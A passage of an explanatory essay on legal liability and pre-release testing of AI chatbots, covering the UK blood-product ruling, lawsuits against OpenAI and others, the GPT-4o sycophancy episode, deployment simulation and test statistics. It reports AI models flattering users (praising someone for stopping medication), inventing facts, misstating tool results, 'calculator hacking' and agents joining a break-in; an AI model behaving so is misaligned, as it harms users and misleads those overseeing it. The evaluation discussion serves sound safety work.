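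The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions on or after 1 March 1988, the day the British law on defective products took effect. Doctors had known since the 1970s that donated blood sometimes carried an unidentified form of hepatitis. Researchers identified the virus only in the late 1980s, and at first no test could show which bags contained it. Routine screening in Britain began in September 1991. The blood authority argued that people were not entitled to expect blood to be free of a risk that nobody could avoid. It also argued that even if the infected bags were defective, the development risks defence applied, because the authority had no way to discover the defect in an individual bag.

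Burton rejected both arguments. The public had received no warning and was entitled to expect clean blood. According to Mondaq's summary, it was wrong even to consider which tests the authority could or should have used. Burton also held that the defence protects a producer only against unknown risks. Once a producer knows of a risk, it supplies the product at its own risk. *The Hepatitis C case*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the authority knew the defect might be present, so its inability to find it in individual bags was irrelevant.

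The result is harsh, because the authority could hardly have stopped supplying hospitals with blood. Burton answered that a producer in this position can insure itself. The cost of the infections then falls on the service as a whole instead of on the few patients who received infected blood. The claimants' compensation came to an estimated £6 million or more. The government did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001) records the government's explanation that it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty.

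Other courts have divided on these questions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already taken Burton's view of the defence in 1995, in a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a crack too fine to detect. But in 1999 a court in Amsterdam allowed the defence to a Dutch blood supplier whose screened blood had still infected a patient with HIV. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, another English judge rejected Burton's view that whether a maker could have avoided the risk is always irrelevant. That disagreement is about what counts as a defect, so it leaves Burton's reading of the defence largely intact, though courts in the EU may consider an English ruling but are not bound by it.

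### Does knowing the class end the defence?

Developers know that some of a chatbot's replies will be sycophantic, but they can't tell in advance which ones, much as the blood authority couldn't tell which bags carried the virus. If Burton's reasoning applies, knowing that some replies will be sycophantic is enough to defeat the defence. Even Calder would then lose the defence, although it would probably win an American negligence case because it was careful.

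The reasoning may not carry over to AI models so easily. Bags of blood differ from one another, while every copy of a model has the same weights. The authority knew that some of the bags it supplied were infected, but a developer that knows about a class of flaw may not know whether its new model has it. If a court treats the model, rather than each reply, as the product, it could fairly ask whether anyone could have discovered the flaw in that model.

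The outcome also depends on how broadly a court describes the known risk. Doctors knew that a virus in donated blood caused a particular disease, which is much more specific than knowing that AI models sometimes misbehave. Burton's argument about insurance suggests a sensible limit, which is to hold a developer to a known risk if it knew enough to estimate the danger and so could insure against it, warn users or delay the release. Sycophantic health advice meets that test, at least since OpenAI's public account of its GPT-4o update in May 2025. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 is less clear, because developers knew about reward hacking in general but not about this form of it.

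A developer that lost this defence could still win the case, because the claimant also has to show that the model was defective. Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, and a court might well decide that nobody is entitled to expect a model that never gets a date wrong. A model that congratulates someone for giving up lithium is different, and a general notice that the assistant can make mistakes probably wouldn't protect its developer, because under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

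### What the AI lawsuits allege

American courts are starting to hear these arguments about chatbots. The rulings below settle which claims can go ahead and where, but not whether a developer should have known of a flaw.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to Futurism, she claimed that Character.AI was a product and that the defendants recklessly released it to the public, including teenagers, despite known dangers. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true. Conway treated the app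 as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegation about known dangers never went to trial.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI mostly disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, adds that OpenAI blamed Raine's misuse of the platform. The company also claimed that it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o, which concerns whether it took reasonable care rather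 than causation.

*Raine* is now part of a coordinated California proceeding, the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) (JCCP 5431). A judge ordered the coordination on 3 February 2026. The order groups similar cases and does not decide fault. In May, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported twelve cases, with claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

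NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that most suits of this kind allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, and that it squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch before a Google model. The claim about warnings is more powerful because, if the plaintiffs can prove it, they will have shown that the company already knew of the danger and won't need to argue about what a better test would have found. The shortened testing would help to show carelessness, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that the missing months of testing would probably have changed the outcome.

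A related federal suit arises from the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. The claims include negligent design and failure to warn. Courthouse News reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit in favour of a similar one in state court.

OpenAI has relied more directly on the limits of its knowledge in a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Abungu expects developers to describe risks narrowly, and OpenAI does so here by describing the risk as one man's plan instead of the risk that a chatbot will encourage violent users.

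### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that the main allegation is deception. The states say OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that insiders warned of the dangers and that the company rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

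A deception claim depends on whether the company's statements about safety were misleading. In many states, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the company knew they were false, although knowledge can increase the penalty. A developer that promises safety without having tested for a flaw could therefore lose even if the flaw was hard to discover. Describing its tests and their limits accurately puts a developer in a better position.

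OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built strong protections for young users, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas also sued the company and Sam Altman that month under consumer protection law. Florida's broader suit, filed earlier, in June, includes claims of product liability and negligence as well as deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Florida may therefore have to argue directly about what OpenAI should have known.

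In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the conduct of AI agents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part in July's break-in at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI discovered it only days later. The groups want a court order instead of damages. Their allegation concerns what a developer should have noticed while testing its models, before releasing them.

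## Flaws that show up often in ordinary use

Some flaws are so common that a few thousand ordinary conversations will contain several examples. A developer has little excuse for missing one of these, because finding it doesn't require a clever attack or an unusual situation. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, presented something as true despite contrary indications in its own written reasoning in about 322 of every 100,000 replies. It misstated what a tool had returned or invented a result in about 207 of every 100,000. Someone who checked 3,000 replies would expect to find about ten claims at odds with the model's reasoning and six false claims about tools. The first count excludes wrong answers when the model's reasoning showed no sign of doubt, so the total number of false statements is presumably higher.

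Flattery can be far more common in conversations about personal matters. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. According to the results quoted by the developer Simon Willison, 9% of these conversations contained sycophancy, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. At a rate of 25%, thirty conversations about relationships would probably include several examples, but testers will miss them if they aren't checking for flattery.

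### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users, and newer data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial when its staff tested it separately.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model agree with users more. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

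The finished update generally did well on OpenAI's usual fixed evaluations of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidates on users, who preferred the replies of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

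OpenAI chose to launch after weighing these results against its expert testers' vague sense that something was off. It had no sycophancy test that could settle the question.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

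Some of the replies were merely silly, as when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Others were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

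Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to an update from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic. A developer that only compares a new model with the previous one can miss a flaw that both have.

### What OpenAI could have known

Accounts differ on how much OpenAI's staff knew before the launch. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI falls short of even the least demanding standard, because its staff had already identified the flaw and needed a test only to learn how bad it was.

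By its own account, OpenAI still falls short of the next standard, which covers what its existing tests would have shown if read properly. The testers' doubts were vague, but OpenAI had also just started rewarding the model for pleasing users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it examined and traced it partly to human ratings. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and models trained to imitate human ratings sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too. Published research had therefore identified this risk of training on users' approval well before the update.

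The good trial results should not have reassured OpenAI much either. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people who received sycophantic replies were more likely to say they would use the AI again, so HH's success in bringing users back was what one would expect from a sycophantic model.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common in AI development, that diagnosing them can be very hard, and that relying on impressions feels risky. If a company held back every model that someone found strange, it would release very few.

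#### The defence that nobody tested for this

Anthropic says that it began evaluating Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before the model's first public release, and Georgetown Law lists two sets of sycophancy tests that anyone could download. This evidence would weaken any argument from OpenAI that such tests were not yet normal practice. OpenAI had also written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, so people could reasonably ask whether it had checked for this. Even if no competitor had tested for sycophancy, the ruling on the tugs without radios suggests that this would not have been a full excuse.

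A better defence is that the available tests might not have caught the flaw. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, writes that OpenAI definitely should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown. One early set, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still uses, has a user state an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research and counts how often the model agrees. Sharma and colleagues checked whether models changed factual answers to suit the user or repeated the user's mistakes. A model could do well on all of these and still praise someone for giving up medication. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), newer benchmarks test for more kinds of sycophancy. One of them, ELEPHANT, measures how much a model affirms a user's flattering view of themselves.

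OpenAI could have written a suitable test cheaply. Its staff could have collected a few hundred messages in which people describe bad plans, had several versions of GPT-4o answer them, and used another model to count the replies that praised the plan. Users noticed the flaw within two days, so a test like this would probably have found it. If OpenAI had downloaded an old test instead, it might have been no better off than Birch, the imaginary company with fifty blunt questions about medication.

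The test would have needed to include the system prompt. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Testing the model without that prompt could have made it look better than the product users received.

Developers still have trouble measuring sycophancy. In November 2025, Anthropic ran automated audits of Claude that lasted dozens of exchanges. On sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, a large improvement. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 continue real conversations in which older Claude models might have been sycophantic, and it corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. The results are consistent, because starting a conversation well is easier than recovering from another model's bad start, but a developer that published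 only the better result would give users too favorable an impression.

Trying to fix sycophancy can also make it harder to find. Adler warned Goldman that training a model against it might teach the model to avoid only obvious sycophancy. Such a model would pass a test made of absurd business plans.

### Deployment simulation step by step

Someone has to think of flattery before they can write a test for it. Developers can reduce this problem with deployment simulation, the replaying of past conversations with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the company has begun using it alongside its other checks. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

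1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details. It left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
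3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list and fix the instructions for the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Because the first step picks messages at random, the share of bad replies is an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use. A developer can cover more situations by paying for more computing power, without inventing more questions. Another advantage is that models seldom recognise the replayed conversations as tests. The method does not work for very rare flaws.

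Deployment simulation might not have caught the GPT-4o flaw. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but plain flattery was not one of them. The closest were reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional dependence. The audit in the third step might have detected the flattery, but only if the auditing model classified it as a fault.

### How accurate the forecasts were

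Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations to test the method on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the fact, and made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without having seen the real rates.

The first test compared how well the simulation and Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of past failures, predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Both methods covered nine kinds of forbidden content, and in 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

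The sample is small, and three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no failures from any model. When smaller changes are included, the simulation's lead shrinks to 20 correct out of 27, compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts.

The researchers also compared the predicted rates with the real ones. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a flaw that really occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. A high correlation is easier to reach when some flaws are hundreds of times more common than others, and it leaves room for large errors in single forecasts. The GPT-5.4 results include some of both kinds, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

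| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for false claims about tools was very accurate. The rate of these claims more than tripled between the two models, and a developer with this forecast could have known before release that it would. The researchers also predicted that the rate of invented facts would fall by half, but it rose.

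Instead of forecasting, a developer could assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues expected their forecasts to be more accurate than this assumption. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better, partly because many of the rates barely changed and the assumption was therefore nearly right.

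When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. These cases matter most for a release decision, but a developer can't know in advance which they will be. A forecast of a large increase seems like a good reason to investigate before release, but a forecast of a large decrease is a weaker reason to relax, given what happened with calculator hacking.

### Calculator hacking

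In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The answer may well be right, but the model has misrepresented how it got there. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

GPT-5.1 showed the new flaw in replays even though it was continuing conversations that had begun with a predecessor, so these replays would have exposed the flaw before release. Replays therefore have an advantage over tests built from past failures, which are best at finding the same failures again.

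This is still only one success, with a fairly common flaw that the researchers already knew about, and they call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is. They know of no other new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with these models, so they had nothing else to try the audit on. They could learn more by running it on several positive controls with different flaws.

OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for missing the flaw in GPT-5.1. Three of the researchers published an early account of the approach in December 2025, the month after the model's release, and even the best method published before the release might not have been enough to find the flaw.

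OpenAI had a grader for calculator hacking for GPT-5.4, but the forecast was still 21 times too low. Anyone who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when it had tripled. Assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

The researchers traced most of this error to the simulated environment by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations matched, any remaining difference had to come from the environment. They suspect the main cause was that the replays ran through different software from the real product, and they have since corrected this.

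Tools cause a more lasting problem. Web pages and files change, so a replayed search may not return what the original did, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the relevant code, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to network services. They tried this on coding sessions by OpenAI's employees and asked a judging model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra material, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

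### What outsiders can do with public conversations

WildChat, the public alternative to a developer's private records, holds about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to the release of their anonymised chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with private data.

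The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly useful for forecasting. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to the real rate. An outside group with access to that model before release could therefore have discovered the flaw, if it had thought of this method and could generate enough replies within the developer's usage limits.

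Outsiders also rarely see a model's full written reasoning, which can show that the model made a claim it had identified as false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error for this kind of misbehaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold. But the error roughly tripled for one flaw, presenting uncertain information as certain.

WildChat works least well for flaws involving tools and longer tasks, including invented facts and false claims about tools. The errors for these flaws were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. People now give models much longer tasks, which a collection of short chats from 2023 can't represent well.

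Public conversations also let evaluators compare models from different companies, which do not share private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. GPT-5.4 may score other OpenAI models too favourably, and the researchers' check with a second judge does not rule this out, because that judge was also an OpenAI model. The researchers also suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect how good the models are in general. Such a ranking could help a customer avoid a careless model, but it is not evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

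### Why one try per question is not enough

A developer who asks a model the right question only once can still miss a common flaw. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single try can miss by testing 18 models repeatedly on a benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

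The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They succeeded at least once in four attempts for every prompt family, so they had the necessary ability. But when the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. For some weaker models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time was as large as 80 percentage points.

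This is partly arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Failure rates in ordinary use may be lower, because the benchmark consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures are weak evidence about flattery or invented facts.

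Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a particular question about medication 3% of the time. A tester who asks the question once has a 97% chance of seeing a safe answer and may record the question as passed. A tester who asks it 100 times has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. The extra 99 replies cost very little to produce, and another model can do most of the reading.

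## Rare flaws and the arithmetic of a clean test

If a model answers a question wrongly 3% of the time, asking it a hundred times will usually expose the error. Many flaws are much rarer, and a test can easily miss them. A developer can calculate the likelihood of such a false certification before running the test.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a message with probability p. It gives an acceptable one with probability 1 − p. If the replies are independent, the chance that two in a row are acceptable is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n replies in a test are acceptable is

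(1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on one such prompt in 1,000 will pass the whole test with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. More often than not, the developer would see a perfect score. Kaur gives the chance of a false certification for other rates and test sizes:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
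|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so the two right-hand columns are beyond all of them.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run. The developer asks which rates would have made a clean run unlikely, with a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

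p ≈ 3 / n

When a test finds no failures in n replies, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 clean replies, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less often than this on prompts of the same kind, but not that it never fails. If users sent a million such requests a day, a failure rate just under the bound would mean about 5,700 failures.

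Kaur wants developers to publish this bound instead of reporting that they observed no harmful output. Outsiders can rarely calculate it themselves. In nine public reports on major models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### One failure in 10 million messages

Deployment simulation allows far bigger tests than a benchmark. But if a flaw occurs once in 10 million replies, a simulation of one million replies has about a 90% chance of missing it. The developer would need to simulate about 30 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

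Users would come across the flaw almost at once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that ChatGPT receives more than 2 billion prompts a day. At 2 billion, the flaw would appear about 200 times a day, or once every seven minutes. For this reason, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent in use.

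A single case may not be enough for anyone to notice a new kind of flaw. After GPT-5.4 came out, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real replies for kinds of misbehaviour they had not listed, and found none. They assumed their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least 10 times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that they could rule out only those occurring more than 2.86 times per 100,000 replies, or about 20 times in the sample. At 2 billion prompts a day, a flaw just below that limit would still occur about 57,000 times daily.

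Grading errors add to the difficulty. Even a very accurate grader, one that wrongly flags only one sound reply in 100,000, will raise about ten false alarms in a million replies. If a flaw appears once in 10 million replies, the sample will probably contain no real case of it, but someone still has to read the flagged replies.

### How far a clean result should change a judgement

An upper bound describes what the test has ruled out, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how much safer it now looks. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the observed result if the model is unsafe divided by the chance of that result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

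In Kaur's main example, an unsafe model fails at some rate p and an acceptable one fails half as often. For a clean run the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Suppose the developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If it fails on 1 in 1,000, the same run lowers the probability only to about 44%.

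A single failure can raise or lower the probability that a model is unsafe, depending on how often the unsafe model would fail. If it would fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts, one failure among 520 raises the probability to about 61%, a larger shift than a clean run would have caused. If it would fail on 1 in 100, one failure lowers the probability to about 13%, because the unsafe model would have failed about five times. For a test of this size, a clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the rate is about 1 in 750. A critic who produces one bad transcript has therefore shown that the flaw exists, but may not have shown that the model is worse than the developer said.

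Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given budget. For a clean run to shift the odds a hundredfold, the developer needs 915 prompts when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000, and more than 900,000 when it is 1 in 100,000.

The ceiling means that if a flaw is rare enough, no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the feasible limit. A clean run of that size can't shift the odds even twofold if the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000, or a hundredfold if it is below about 1 in 11,000. For harms rarer than this, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. Some catastrophic misuse may be this rare, though nobody has good figures for how often it occurs.

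### Testing the assumptions

The limit of 100,000 prompts is a choice. OpenAI has already analysed more than a million conversations, and a test with a million prompts could detect flaws ten times rarer. A flaw that occurs once in 10 million messages would still be far too rare to detect. The choice to compare against a model that fails half as often matters less, because comparing against one that never fails would still require about half as many prompts.

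The assumption of independent trials is more doubtful, because people often write benchmarks by rewording a few templates. If a model handles one version safely, it'll probably handle the others safely too, so they add less information than their number suggests. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely the results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153. The upper bound after a clean run then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur chose these values as an illustration, and warns that the correction is only approximate.

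Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model shows how this can confuse a reader. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five replies to each, and found that four prompts, or about 1.2%, had produced a worse answer than a fixed refusal. Users receive replies, though, and readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 replies were bad because Anthropic did not publish the number of bad replies.

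The formula works even if some prompts are riskier than others, as long as testers draw each message at random from real use and sample one reply. In that case, p is the average over all messages. But a fixed benchmark may not contain the dangerous wording, and running the same 520 prompts again won't add it. Angell and colleagues show how much wording can matter. They had a model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated how often five small models would comply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they put the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply at less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings.

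Benchmark prompts as a group also differ from what ordinary users write. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the messages. A clean run on one kind of prompt doesn't limit how often a model might fail on another kind unless the tester can show how the two are related. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and benchmarks like these may well be closer to what attackers write.

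Kaur's boundary also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. A tester worried that a model might praise people for giving up medication could also count milder failures, such as not mentioning a doctor. These are more common, so a smaller test can measure them. But the tester must then assume that a model with few mild failures also has few dangerous ones.

### Why a clean result needs a positive control

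Benchmarks are poor at finding rare flaws because each prompt is unlikely to reveal one. A skilled red team can do much better. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign finds harmful output in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this for a flaw with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

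If the campaign also found harmful output in 85% of acceptable models, its success rate against unsafe models would be the same, but five failed campaigns together would shift the odds less than the single failed campaign did before. Companies that advertise how often their attacks succeed usually don't report how often those attacks find harmful output in acceptable models. A campaign of a hundred messages also counts as only one trial, because each message depends on the answers to earlier ones.

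No formula gives these percentages for a team of people, so somebody has to measure them using a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. Suppose Calder, the imaginary company whose psychiatrists found nothing in a month, started with even odds that its model had the flaw. If fresh teams of psychiatrists catch the flaw in 90% of campaigns against a control and wrongly report it in 10% of campaigns against a sound model, the chance that Calder's model has the flaw is now 10%. If they catch it in only 10% and wrongly report it in 1%, the chance is still about 48%, and Calder has learned almost nothing from the month of work. Without a control, Calder can't tell which case it is in.

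The control's flaw has to appear about as rarely as the one the developer is worried about. If a copy praised quitting medication in half its replies, catching it would show only that the psychiatrists can spot an obvious fault. Measuring the rate of false reports is even harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A few campaigns also give only a rough estimate. If the teams catch the flaw in nine campaigns out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

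Benchmarks also need controls, mainly to check the grader. If the grader catches only 80% of dangerous replies, a flaw that occurs in 1 in 1,000 replies appears to occur in 1 in 1,250, and the chance of a clean run on 520 prompts rises from 59% to 66%. Williams and colleagues could test their assumption by planting ten examples of an unfamiliar flaw among 700,000 replies and checking whether the audit reports it.

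### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them to occur. These methods all start from a definition of the failure, so they can help a developer that knows of a class of flaw but not its rate. They would not have uncovered calculator hacking before anyone had thought of it.

Anthropic researchers extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. A model that refuses a harmful request today may comply once in 1,000 attempts, so each prompt has its own probability of producing the harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for a few hundred prompts and keep the ten highest. They write Q(n) for the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. For the riskiest prompts, the quantity

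−log(−log Q(n))

should rise in a roughly straight line as log n increases. They fit the line to the ten prompts and extend it to estimate how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger sample.

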